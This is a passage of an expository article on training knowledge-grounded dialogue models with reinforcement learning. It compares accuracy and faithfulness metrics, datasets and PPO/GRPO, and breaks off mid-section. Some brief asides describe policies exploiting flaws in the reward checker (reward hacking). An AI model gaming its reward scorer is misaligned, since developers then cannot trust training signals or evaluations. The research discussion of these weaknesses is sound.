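# Balancing faithfulness and accuracy rewards in knowledge-grounded dialogue

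## What do accuracy and faithfulness mean for a system that answers from a text?

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system is a language model that converses with a person and takes its facts from a text supplied with the conversation. For example, it might answer questions about pension rules from a government help page, or chat about surfing from a sentence of Wikipedia. But during pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model also learns many facts, and claims that are only nearly true, from huge amounts of general text. Its replies tend to mix these with facts from the supplied text.

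One remedy is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a scoring function grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The grade can reward accuracy, meaning agreement with a good reply that a person wrote for the same turn. It can also reward faithfulness, meaning that the supplied text supports every claim in the reply. A reply can have one quality without the other, so whoever designs the reward has to decide how much weight to give each.

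At each turn, the system receives the conversation history, which is everything both speakers have written so far, and the knowledge text, which is the passage it should answer from. It then writes one reply. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, require the reply to be faithful to the text and to sound natural after the previous turns. Copying a sentence from the text is therefore not enough, because a user may ask a question whose answer the text only implies. The paper also assumes that the right passage has already been selected. In a working product, a search step selects the passage and sometimes selects the wrong one.

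### Agreement, support and truth

In a conversation from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a user has been asking about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and now wants to know how old he was when it came out. The knowledge text includes his date of birth (25 February 1943), his role as lead guitarist of the Beatles, and the album's release date (November 1968). The reply in the conversation is that he was 25. Here, that is the reference answer, the human-written reply with which other replies are compared. The other replies in this table are made up to show how the standards differ.

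| Reply | Does it match the reference answer? | Does the text support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was 25." | yes | yes | yes |
| "He was 25, and the album was a film soundtrack." | mostly | only the first half | yes |
| "He was 25," from a text without his date of birth | yes | no | yes |
| "He was the lead guitarist of the Beatles." | no | yes | yes |
| "He was 34," from a text that misprints 1943 as 1934 | only if the reference repeats the misprint | yes | no |
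| "He was 28." | no | no | no |

The soundtrack reply is true, since *Wonderwall Music* was a film soundtrack, but it still counts as a hallucination under the definition that Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) use in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. They count any reply that the knowledge text cannot fully verify, "even if it is true in the real world". The reason is that a reader can check a reply against the text but not against the model's memory, and the next detail from that memory may well be false. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025), which concerns single questions rather than dialogue, gives an example where this matters more than it does for Beatles trivia. A prospective student asks what a country requires, the references list documents A and B, and the model adds a plausible C. The references don't support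 that addition, even if C turns out to be a real requirement.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), a study of summaries, draws the line less strictly. It labels a sentence "fabricated" only if the document does not contradict it and neither the document nor outside world knowledge supports it, so a true addition from outside does not get that label. The same reply can therefore count as a hallucination in one dataset and as something milder in another, and when two papers report different rates, the difference may partly reflect their definitions.

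The third row describes a lucky guess or, more likely, an answer recalled from pretraining. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests for this, again in question answering rather than dialogue, by posing each question once with a context that is sufficient to answer it and once with a context that is not. A correct answer given without sufficient context may indicate that the model relied on what it learned in pretraining. A score based only on agreement with the reference would give that answer full marks.

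If the text misprints a number as 34, a system that answers "34" is still faithful. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues describe faithfulness to documents "we implicitly trust" as a more limited goal than truthfulness. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues also do not judge whether a claim is true, and leave the quality of the source to a separate measure. An accuracy reward may miss the error too, because the person who writes the reference answer usually works from the same text. If that person trusts the misprint, the reference will also give 34. Neither reward measures truth in the world, although both will often correlate with it when the texts are reliable.

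### What counts as support

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, define faithfulness in the language of logic. Let K be the set of facts in the knowledge text and u the reply. The reply is faithful if there is a non-empty subset Γ of K such that

Γ ⊨ u,

which means that u has to be true whenever every member of Γ is true. A reply may rest on several facts from the text, but it cannot rest on none.

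Human judges need a test that is easier to apply. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues propose putting "According to the text" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary hearer would agree. The judge first has to restate the reply so that it stands alone. For example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* came out". Nearly every reply in conversation needs some repair of this kind, because speakers rely on pronouns and on what the other person just asked. Judges therefore need the conversation history to assess faithfulness, even though faithfulness is a relation between the reply and the text.

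Judges applying the test can disagree about how much inference to allow. The text about Harrison gives his dates but not his age, so the judge has to subtract. In a harder case from the same paper, the text gives the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the judge has to decide whether it supports the claim that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the judge also needs to know that these three films make up the trilogy, which some people know and others don't.

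Admissions of ignorance are also hard to classify. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering for businesses, separates correctness (the response contains the expected answer) from faithfulness (the available evidence supports its claims). Under that scheme, a system that acknowledges missing evidence when the question was answerable is faithful but incorrect. Dziri, Milton and colleagues put "I'm not sure about that" in a separate class, "generic", along with "Sounds good". The logical definition above, taken literally, does not cover such a reply, since a sentence about surfing does not entail that the speaker doesn't know something. A system that always pleads ignorance never claims anything false, so whoever designs a reward has to decide how to score these replies.

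### Two failed replies

Du and Ji (2023) give the clearest statement of the subject in *Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations*. They train a dialogue model on a weighted sum of an accuracy score and a faithfulness score, and motivate this approach with two replies from a large language model, each with a different fault.

In the first example, a user who has been asking about SpaceX rockets asks whether the system knows anything about space elevators. The knowledge text is one sentence saying that the design would let vehicles travel along a cable from a planet's surface into space without large rockets. The human reference is a friendly paraphrase of it. The model instead explains that a space elevator is a proposed transportation system, that its cable is anchored to the surface at one end, with the other end in space, and that centrifugal force holds the cable up. Du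 and Ji mark the reply "unfaithful". It is roughly right as popular science, but it belongs with the soundtrack in the table because most of its content comes from somewhere other than the text.

In the second, a user asks how to apply for Medicare, the US public health insurance that mainly serves older people. The knowledge text, from the Social Security Administration, explains that people who are within three months of 65, or older, and do not want monthly benefits yet can use the online retirement application to sign up for Medicare alone and apply for the other benefits later. It then advises readers to find out first how waiting will affect their lifetime benefits and health coverage. The reference answer includes only the instructions to use the online application and leave the rest for later. The model's reply begins the same way, but its second sentence warns that waiting may affect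 benefits and coverage. Du and Ji mark the reply "semantically incorrect" and present it as a case where irrelevant material in the text draws the model away from the relevant span.

This second label is harder to defend than the first. The reply does change the emphasis, since the text presents waiting as an option and the reply dwells on it as a hazard. But if each sentence began with "According to the text", most hearers would probably accept both. The reference answer is itself incomplete, because it omits the age condition, which would matter a good deal to a user of 40. The label seems to reflect in large part how much the reply differs from the reference answer.

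Du and Ji want replies that are coherent with the conversation. Because the way to evaluate coherence varies from task to task, they use accuracy, meaning agreement with a reference reply, roughly as a stand-in. This is useful when the text is long, because it steers the model toward the part that a person thought relevant. But the model also picks up whatever that person got wrong or left out. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues also point out that comparing a reply with a reference does not show whether the text supports the reply.

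### Where the conversations come from

How much one can trust the reference answers depends on how people produced them, which differs a lot across the three datasets that matter most here.

In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired up crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. One played a curious "apprentice" and the other a knowledgeable "wizard". Before each of the wizard's turns, a search system showed the wizard passages from the Wikipedia article on the original topic and from seven articles that matched the last two turns. The wizard selected one relevant sentence, or an option for using none, and then wrote a reply. The researchers told wizards not to parrot the sentence and to present the knowledge in a fun and engaging way. They collected 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns on 1,365 topics, including commuting and Gouda cheese.

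People who have to be engaging tell stories about themselves. In one dialogue the apprentice wants to learn to surf but fears sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The chosen sentence defines surfing, but the wizard replies that they absolutely love to surf and find riding a wave exhilarating. This is good conversation but a problematic reference answer for a machine that should stick to a text. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues found that 44% of the wizard replies in the training data use the first person, and an automatic classifier classified only 23% of the replies as entailed by the chosen evidence.

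Human judges reached similar figures. Dziri, Milton and colleagues had two linguists label 200 replies. The linguists, who agreed closely with each other, found that 19.7% were hallucinated outright, 42.3% mixed hallucinated with supported content, and 24.1% were faithful and responsive to the conversation. Crowd workers who labelled 4,000 replies found hallucination in 74.4% of them, compared with the linguists' combined 62%. In the largest audit, which Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues carried out for FaithDial, 20.9% of replies were faithful. All three estimates, from different samples and judges, put faithful replies at about a quarter or less.

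FaithDial is the repaired version. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues first discarded the conversations in which the wizard had no knowledge sentence to work from. Crowd workers then labelled each wizard reply in the remaining dialogues and rewrote the bad ones. They had to replace unsupported content with supported content, paraphrase the text instead of copying segments of it, and admit ignorance where the text held no answer while still moving the conversation along. When an edit made the user's next turn incoherent, they edited that turn too. They changed 84.7% of the wizard replies and 28.1% of the user's turns, across 5,649 dialogues. In a check of 500 edited replies, three new workers judged 94.4% faithful by majority vote.

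In the surfing dialogue, the wizard now explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks, and then paraphrases the definition. This reply is a much better example for a machine to copy. However, no sentence about surfing entails that the speaker is a bot, so the annotators used a somewhat looser notion of support than the paper's formal definition.

The third dataset, MultiDoc2Dial, is closer to a help desk than to a chat. It is built from the dialogues in *doc2dial* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2020), which derived the outline of each dialogue from the structure of a document and had crowd workers write the turns. *MultiDoc2Dial* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2021) cut those dialogues into segments and joined segments from different documents, so that the topic shifts partway through, as it might in a real enquiry. Thirty contributors rewrote more than 6,000 turns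 that no longer made sense in their new place. The dataset contains 4,796 dialogues that draw on 488 documents about Social Security, veterans' affairs, motor vehicles and student aid. The Medicare question is typical. The dataset leaves out questions that the documents cannot answer, so a system trained on it has little chance to learn when to reply that the documents contain no answer.

The full MultiDoc2Dial task includes finding the right passage among all the documents, but Du and Ji skip that step and give the model the correct passage. These passages average 106 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), while the knowledge texts in FaithDial average 27. A FaithDial wizard reply is about 20 tokens long, so it can cover most of the text, and a model that repeats the entire text will usually include the answer. A MultiDoc2Dial reply is about 22 tokens long, roughly a fifth of the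 passage, so a model can be entirely faithful by copying word for word and still miss the answer because it copied the wrong part.

### Training a model on a score

The usual way to train on these datasets is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The model receives the history and the text, and training raises the probability it gives to each token of the reference answer. The model therefore also learns the faults in the references. When Dziri, Milton and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on Wizard of Wikipedia, 81.2% of its replies contained hallucination, compared with 62% of the human replies.

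Reinforcement learning doesn't need a person to write the reply first. The model samples a reply, a scoring function gives it a number (the reward), and a training step makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Researchers call the model a policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For Du and Ji, the situation is the history, the knowledge text and the tokens produced so far, and the action is the next token. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats the whole reply as one action. In either case, the model usually receives a score only at the end of the reply, because checking half a sentence against a reference answer is of little use.

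Whether a reward of 0.6 is good depends on how hard the question is. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. The two algorithms that dominate this literature estimate the expected reward in different ways.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Du and Ji use, trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. If the network predicts 0.5 and the reply earns 0.6, training makes the tokens of that reply somewhat more probable. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far a single update can move the policy, which prevents one lucky sample from changing it too much. PPO has a reputation for needing a lot of compute and being hard to tune. Baheti and colleagues complain that it needs fresh batches of the model's own replies throughout training, is sensitive to its settings, and can become unstable.

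Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the value network. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it for mathematical reasoning. The policy samples several replies to the same prompt, and each reply competes with its siblings. In the form that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, reply i with reward Rᵢ has the advantage

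Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four replies to the Harrison question receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the advantages are roughly 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training makes the first two replies more likely and the last two less likely. If all four had received 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, however good the replies were. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves the memory a value network would occupy, but people often run it with far more samples per prompt because it computes advantages only by comparing replies within the group.

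Both algorithms usually come with a brake, the KL penalty (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, already used one to stop a policy from drifting too far from the language model it started as. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate for a single token as

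β × (log probability under the policy − log probability under the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the brake. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.25, the difference in natural logarithms is about 0.69, and with β at 0.1 the deduction is about 0.07. Over a whole reply such deductions add up, and a policy that strays into strange text to please the scoring function pays for it token by token. In PPO the deduction normally comes out of the reward, while standard GRPO puts it in the training loss. Some recent projects leave it out, among them GLM-4.5 and Olmo, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

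The penalty measures how far the policy is from the starting model, and the knowledge text affects it only as part of the prompt. If the starting model learned from Wizard of Wikipedia to produce invented anecdotes about surfing, the penalty also discourages the policy from moving away from that behavior, and the reward has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

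## How are accuracy and faithfulness measured automatically?

During training, a policy generates tens of thousands of replies, far more than people could grade, so a program has to compute the reward. The simplest programs count the words a reply shares with the reference answer or the knowledge text. More elaborate ones use a second language model to estimate whether the knowledge text supports the reply's claims.

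An example from Du and Ji's *Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations* is short enough to score by hand. A user who hopes to become an accountant asks to know more about accounting. The knowledge text is a single 32-word sentence. It gives accounting's nickname, "language of business", says that accounting measures an organization's economic results and communicates them to various users, and lists some of those users. The human reference is only "Accounting has been called the 'language of business'." One of Du and Ji's trained models copies 31 of the 32 words in the knowledge text, leaving out only "which". Du and Ji report scores only as averages over whole test sets, so the scores for this example were calculated by hand, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

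### Agreement with the reference answer

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts how many of the reply's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in the reference. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which describes a program for computing BLEU on graphics processors during training, gives the formula

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ).

Here pₙ is the share of the reply's n-grams that match. Normally n runs from 1 to 4 and each weight wₙ is 1/4, so the second factor is the geometric mean of the four shares. BP is a brevity penalty. It equals 1 when the reply is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where c is the number of words in the reply and r is the number in the reference.

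The near-verbatim copy contains "of" three times and "the" twice, but the reference contains each only once, so BLEU counts one match for each. That leaves 8 matching words out of 31, 7 matching pairs out of 30, 6 triples out of 29 and 5 four-word sequences out of 28. The geometric mean of these four fractions is about 0.22. The copy contains the entire reference answer but scores low because it has 23 extra words. A reply that stopped after "Accounting has been called" would have a perfect match rate for all four lengths, and only the brevity penalty, exp(1 − 8/4) or about 0.37, would lower its score.

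Du and Ji use SacreBLEU, a version of BLEU with fixed settings and a 0 to 100 scale, as their accuracy reward. Post (2018) introduced it in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* after finding that scores from commonly used configurations differed by up to 1.8 points, mainly because researchers split and cleaned the reference texts in different ways before scoring.

BLEU works best when it pools the counts from a whole test set, but a reward has to score one reply at a time. If a reply shares no run of four words with the reference, p₄ is zero and so is the whole score, unless the program adds a small correction (smoothing). Short conversational replies often have this problem, and replies of fewer than four words, such as "Yes", always do.

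ROUGE-L is more forgiving about gaps. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the reply gives precision, P, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall, R. The usual score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which runs from 0 to 1, although papers often multiply it by 100. For the copy, the common sequence is the full 8-word reference, so precision is 8/31, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.41. Neither metric gives credit for a paraphrase in new words. "It's how companies talk about money" shares no word with the reference and would score zero on both.

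Exact match is stricter still. In its plain form, it gives 1 if the reply matches the reference, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. This is of little use in dialogue, where "He was 25" and "He'd have been 25" are equally good answers. For long answers, the usual variant counts how many short reference answers, such as a name or a date, appear anywhere in the text. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) use exact match to check long answers to single questions over retrieved passages. Qwen3.5-9B scores about 45 out of 100 on this check before they train it.

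### Overlap with the knowledge text

Token F1 uses the same harmonic mean but ignores word order. When it measures faithfulness, precision is the share of the reply's words that occur in the knowledge text, and recall is the share of the knowledge text's words that occur in the reply.

| Reply to the accounting question | Words | Shared with the text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
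| Human reference | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Near-verbatim copy | 31 | 31 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same copy with "not" inserted | 32 | 31 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The text supports every word of the human answer, yet the answer scores less than half as much as the copy because F1 includes recall. (Some programs remove "a", "an" and "the" before counting. The human answer then shares 7 words with a text of 28, and its F1 is again 0.40.) Recall makes sense for comparing a reply with a reference answer, because a good reply should convey what the reference conveys. But a reply doesn't have to convey everything in the knowledge text, and in conversation it usually shouldn't. Scoring by precision alone would be fair to the human answer, but it would also give full marks to the one-word reply "Accounting".

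Researchers disagree on what a high token F1 means. Du and Ji report token F1 as a measure of faithfulness. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues compute the same quantity but also treat a high score as a sign of copying. They praise a model whose F1 of 55.8 was the lowest among the models they trained only on FaithDial from the same starting point.

BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. A pretrained language model turns each token of both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The program then calculates sᵢⱼ, the cosine similarity between token i of the reply and token j of the other text. Precision averages the best match of each of the reply's m tokens, and recall does the same for the n tokens of the other text:

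P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ  and  R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ.

The final score is again the harmonic mean. If a reply says "lenders" where the text has "creditors", token F1 finds no match but BERTScore finds a close one. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced the metric for comparing generated text with references, and recommends a large version of the language model RoBERTa for English. Du and Ji use it for their faithfulness reward, with the knowledge text as the reference. Since BERTScore includes recall, it too favors replies that cover the whole text.

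Cosine similarity can in theory range from −1 to 1, but BERTScores usually fall in a narrow band whose position depends on the settings. Du and Ji's averages lie between 91 and 99 on a scale of 100, while the token F1 of the same models ranges from 47 to 95. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues report BERTScores between 0.29 and 0.50. For a T5 model fine-tuned on FaithDial, the two papers report 95.13 and 0.41 respectively. The replies they scored were not identical, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. More likely, the papers computed BERTScore with different underlying models, or one used an optional rescaling step that spreads the scores over a wider range.

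### Similarity is not support

The last row of the table shows a more serious defect than the bias toward length. Adding one word to the copy, so that it reads "Accounting has not been called the 'language of business'", makes it contradict the text but lowers its F1 only from 0.98 to 0.97. That is still more than twice the score of the faithful human answer. BERTScore probably also falls only a little, because the extra word slightly changes the vectors of its neighbors but nearly every token still closely matches one in the text.

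BLEU penalizes an inserted word for disrupting the wording, regardless of how the word affects the meaning. Inserting "not" into the eight-word reference lowers its BLEU from 100 to about 66, and inserting "often" in the same place lowers it by exactly as much, because either word breaks up the same runs of matching words.

Higher overlap with the source can even indicate a hallucination. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested hallucination detectors that need little compute on HaluEval, a dataset whose hallucinated answers, dialogue replies and summaries came from ChatGPT under instructions to be plausible but wrong. The hallucinated replies tended to overlap more with the source than the faithful ones did, so the researchers treated high ROUGE-L and BERTScore values as signs of hallucination. Rewarding overlap on this data would have pushed a policy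 toward the hallucinated replies. The pattern is partly a product of how HaluEval was made, and a model that invents facts at random would show the opposite. But a trained policy is more likely to produce plausible errors than random ones.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier directly estimates whether one text supports another. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and usually outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To measure faithfulness, the knowledge text serves as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. The probability of entailment can then be the reward. Inserting "not" into a supported reply should make a good classifier shift most of the probability from entailment to contradiction.

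The neutral class matters too. "The album was a film soundtrack" is a hallucination if the source text never mentions films, but it doesn't contradict the text, so a reward that only penalized contradiction would miss it.

Faujdar and Kadvani use a classifier with 184 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), designed for inputs of at most 512 tokens. In their summarization tests, it detected hallucinations better when they raised the limit on the source text from 800 to 1,600 characters, but worse when they raised it to 3,200, which took most inputs past 512 tokens. A FaithDial sentence or an average MultiDoc2Dial passage fits easily within 512 tokens. When a whole document is too long, as it often is, the program has to split it into pieces, score the reply against each piece and keep the best score.

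Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind for dialogue, the FaithDial critic (also called FaithCritic). They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 34,000 examples from their existing annotations. The negative examples were about 14,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies that crowd workers had labelled as hallucinated. The roughly 20,000 positive examples were original replies that the workers had found faithful, plus the rewritten replies. The critic reads the knowledge text and a reply and labels the reply faithful or hallucinated. Papers usually report the percentage of a model's replies that the critic labels hallucinated, so lower is better.

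The abstract of the FaithDial paper claims that training on these examples improves performance on a benchmark called BEGIN by 12.8 points of F1, compared with existing datasets for dialogue coherence. BEGIN contains 11,059 replies that three language models wrote for three dialogue datasets, with human labels. The paper's results table, however, gives the figures as accuracy:

| Training data for the classifier | Accuracy on BEGIN |
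|---|---|
| FaithDial critic examples | 71.6% |
| MNLI, general entailment | 61.1% |
| DNLI, contradictions in dialogue | 59.8% |
| DECODE, contradictions in dialogue | 58.8% |

The 12.8-point gain is over DECODE, the weakest of the alternatives. The gain over MNLI, which is unrelated to dialogue, is 10.5 points. Both gains are real but modest, and the absolute figure is hard to interpret. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports that annotators found only 23.3% of BEGIN's replies fully attributable to the text. A rule that rejected every reply would therefore be right about 77% of the time, if generic replies count as unfaithful.

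The critic may also have learned to detect style as well as whether the knowledge supports a reply. Its negative examples are all original wizard replies, full of personal anecdotes, while many of its positive examples come from a small team of editors who wrote as a bot, so a classifier could separate many of them by style alone. However, a classifier trained only on MNLI reaches 81.6% accuracy on the critic's test examples, close to the critic's 86.5%, so ordinary entailment must account for much of the task.

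### Replies that depend on the conversation

Most of these metrics take the reply and the text as input, but not the conversation history. Nandwani and colleagues give an example where this causes problems. A user asks whether a Social Security account is free of charge, the text mentions a free account, and a natural reply is "Yes, of course". This reply shares no words with the text, so its token F1 is zero. Without the user's question, a classifier also has no claim to check against the text.

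The Q² metric fails on such replies for a related reason. It generates questions from the reply, has a question-answering model answer them from the knowledge text, and compares those answers with the reply's, using either word overlap or an entailment model. For the reply "it is a comedy", in a conversation about the film *Home Alone*, Q² generated the question "What is it called?". The answer from the text was "home alone" and the answer from the reply was "a comedy", so Q² penalized the reply even though it was faithful.

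Nandwani and colleagues propose a metric that includes the history, PMI-Faith. An off-the-shelf language model calculates the probability of the reply r twice, once with both the document d and the history h in its input, and once with the history alone:

PMI-Faith = log P(r | d, h) − log P(r | h).

If the document raises the probability of a reply from 0.001 to 0.02, the score is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. The score is 0 if the document makes no difference and negative if it makes the reply less likely. It has no fixed upper limit, so the researchers rescale it using example data. PMI-Faith measures how much the document influenced the reply, which is not quite the same as whether the document supports it. If a reply copies a long sentence from the document but inserts a "not", the document makes that word less likely but most of the others much more likely, so the total score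 can remain high.

A trained classifier can also take the conversation history as input. Naseem, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment*, trained a scorer with 435 million parameters that reads the document, the conversation and the reply. They trained it on pairs of examples from six entailment datasets. The examples in each pair shared a premise or a hypothesis but had different labels, and the model learned to score the entailed one higher. For some versions, they also paired a correct reply with a different question about the same document, to teach the scorer to give lower scores to replies that are on topic but answer something else. The scorer outputs a single number with no fixed range, and only differences between replies are meaningful. That is enough for reinforcement learning, but the score combines faithfulness and relevance, so a low score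 doesn't show whether a reply is unfaithful or irrelevant.

### Checking one sentence at a time

Judging a whole reply at once can miss a small error in a long, mostly faithful passage. *MiniCheck* (2024) instead checks each sentence against the source text. The model gives each sentence a score, and a sentence normally counts as supported if it scores above 0.5. When there are several documents, only one has to support the sentence.

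In one example, a summary sentence states that some airlines consider weather and labor problems outside their control, but that experts disagree. An expert quoted in the transcript accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. One of the sentence's four facts is wrong, so the whole sentence is unsupported.

MiniCheck's training data is designed to teach a model to distinguish support from similarity. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences taken together. It then wrote new versions with one of the two sentences missing. Both versions are about the same things, but only the original supports the claim, so a model cannot tell them apart by counting the words they share with the claim.

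Pham and colleagues use a newer and larger descendant, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, as a training reward. For an answer y with n sentences, the reward is

R(y) = (number of sentences whose probability of support is at least ½) / n.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a four-sentence answer with one unsupported sentence gets 0.75. Punctuation can change the score. "He was 25, and the album was a film soundtrack" counts as one unsupported sentence and should get 0. If it is split into two sentences, the first passes and the reply gets 0.5, provided the checker correctly identifies who "he" refers to. *MiniCheck* assumes that each sentence makes sense by itself and leaves pronouns to a separate rewriting step. That assumption is less safe in dialogue than in the long, single-turn answers that Pham and colleagues study. A sentence copied from the source almost always passes.

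Splitting a reply into single claims avoids the dependence on full stops, but the verdicts on those claims must then be combined. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) checks each claim with a small entailment model and flags the whole response if the model predicts with high confidence that the source contradicts any claim. Under that rule, a reply with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim fails, whereas an average would give it 0.9. The strict rule suits a filter that decides whether to show a reply to a user. An average is often more useful for training, because a policy that reduces its errors from three to one should receive a higher reward.

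### Language models as judges

The most flexible checker is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade the reply. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) includes a typical prompt for two recent models, Gemma-4-E4B and Command-R7B. The prompt contains a question, the reference evidence, a candidate answer and a definition of hallucination. The model must answer with one word, "True" if the answer is hallucinated or "False" if the evidence fully supports it. This verdict is easy to turn into a reward of 0 or 1, but it is coarse, so under GRPO the policy learns nothing from a group of replies that all pass.

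Other prompts require more detailed judgments. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), which deals with summaries, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash must give a reason and quote the shortest unsupported span they can find, or write "none" if they find none. In *HalluScan* (2026), the judge splits the response into claims, and the score is the fraction it considers supported.

The prompt's wording also determines which quality the judge measures. Under the *HalluScan* prompt, the judge assesses claims against the supplied context and general knowledge, so it may accept the soundtrack claim because it is true, even though the text doesn't support it. The prompt for Gemma and Command-R7B counts both unsupported and incorrect information as hallucination, so a judge might reject an answer that faithfully repeats a misprint. With the summary prompt, the judge checks only against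 the article, which is closer to what a faithfulness reward needs. For dialogue, the judge would also need the conversation history.

### The cost of scoring during training

Faujdar and Kadvani timed several of these methods on a laptop without a graphics processor. ROUGE-L scored about 900 replies a second, BERTScore with a small underlying model about 62, and the entailment classifier 3.9. At those speeds, a training run with 10,000 prompts and eight sampled replies to each would need about a minute and a half to score all 80,000 replies with ROUGE-L, 22 minutes with BERTScore and nearly six hours with the classifier. Their sentence-by-sentence version compared every sentence of a summary with every piece of a long article. It needed about twenty times as many classifier calls, which would take nearly five days for the same run. Graphics processors shorten all these times, and a dialogue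 reply of one or two sentences needs far fewer calls than a summary.

| Metric | Compares the reply with | Range | Effect of inserting "not" | Work for each reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU | reference | 0 to 100 | same as for any inserted word | counting |
| ROUGE-L | reference | 0 to 1 | small | counting |
| Exact match (plain) | reference | 0 or 1 | same as for any changed word | string comparison |
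| Token F1 | text | 0 to 1 | small | counting |
| BERTScore | text | −1 to 1, in practice a narrow band | probably small | a small or medium-sized model reads both texts |
| Entailment classifier or FaithDial critic | text | probability from 0 to 1, or a label | should be large | one reading by a medium-sized model |
| Sentence checker | text | 0 to 1 | the affected sentence should fail | one reading per sentence |
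| Language model as judge | text, often with the question | a verdict, or 0 to 1 | should be large | one or more calls to a large model |

Using a large judge to check every fact separately takes many calls. In *MiniCheck*'s example, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. *MiniCheck* reports that its own 770-million-parameter model costs 1/400 as much as GPT-4 and is about as accurate on the paper's benchmark.

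In PPO and GRPO, the policy can't learn from a batch of replies until they have been scored, so a slow checker delays the whole run. Pham and colleagues therefore train against the 7-billion-parameter checker and keep a larger judge from a different model family, Gemma-4-31B, for the final evaluation. With a separate judge, a policy that exploits the checker's mistakes also doesn't automatically get a good final score. Du and Ji, by contrast, evaluate the trained model with four metrics, including the two used in their reward, SacreBLEU and BERTScore.

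## What happens when only one of them is rewarded?

Training on a single reward improves what it measures and leaves the policy free to change in other ways. A faithfulness checker that doesn't receive the user's question gives the same score to a relevant reply and an irrelevant one. If the reward instead compares the reply with a reference answer, the score is the same whether the model's answer came from the knowledge text or from pretraining. In experiments, the harm from these weaknesses varies a lot from model to model.

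### Faithfulness alone

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, trained dialogue models with a faithfulness reward and a KL penalty, a method they call reinforcement learning for factual consistency (RLFC). They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia and on CMU_DoG, a dataset of conversations about well-known films with Wikipedia articles as the source. The film articles are long, so the researchers split them into sentences and gave the model only the most relevant one.

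The reward model is an entailment classifier built on BERT-Large. Each training example pairs a knowledge text K with a reply u and a human label z, which is 1 if the reply uses and follows the text and 0 if it doesn't. The pairs come from three public datasets, one of which is BEGIN. The classifier outputs a score R(K, u) between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the average of

−[z log R(K, u) + (1 − z) log(1 − R(K, u))].

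If the text supports the reply, the penalty is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

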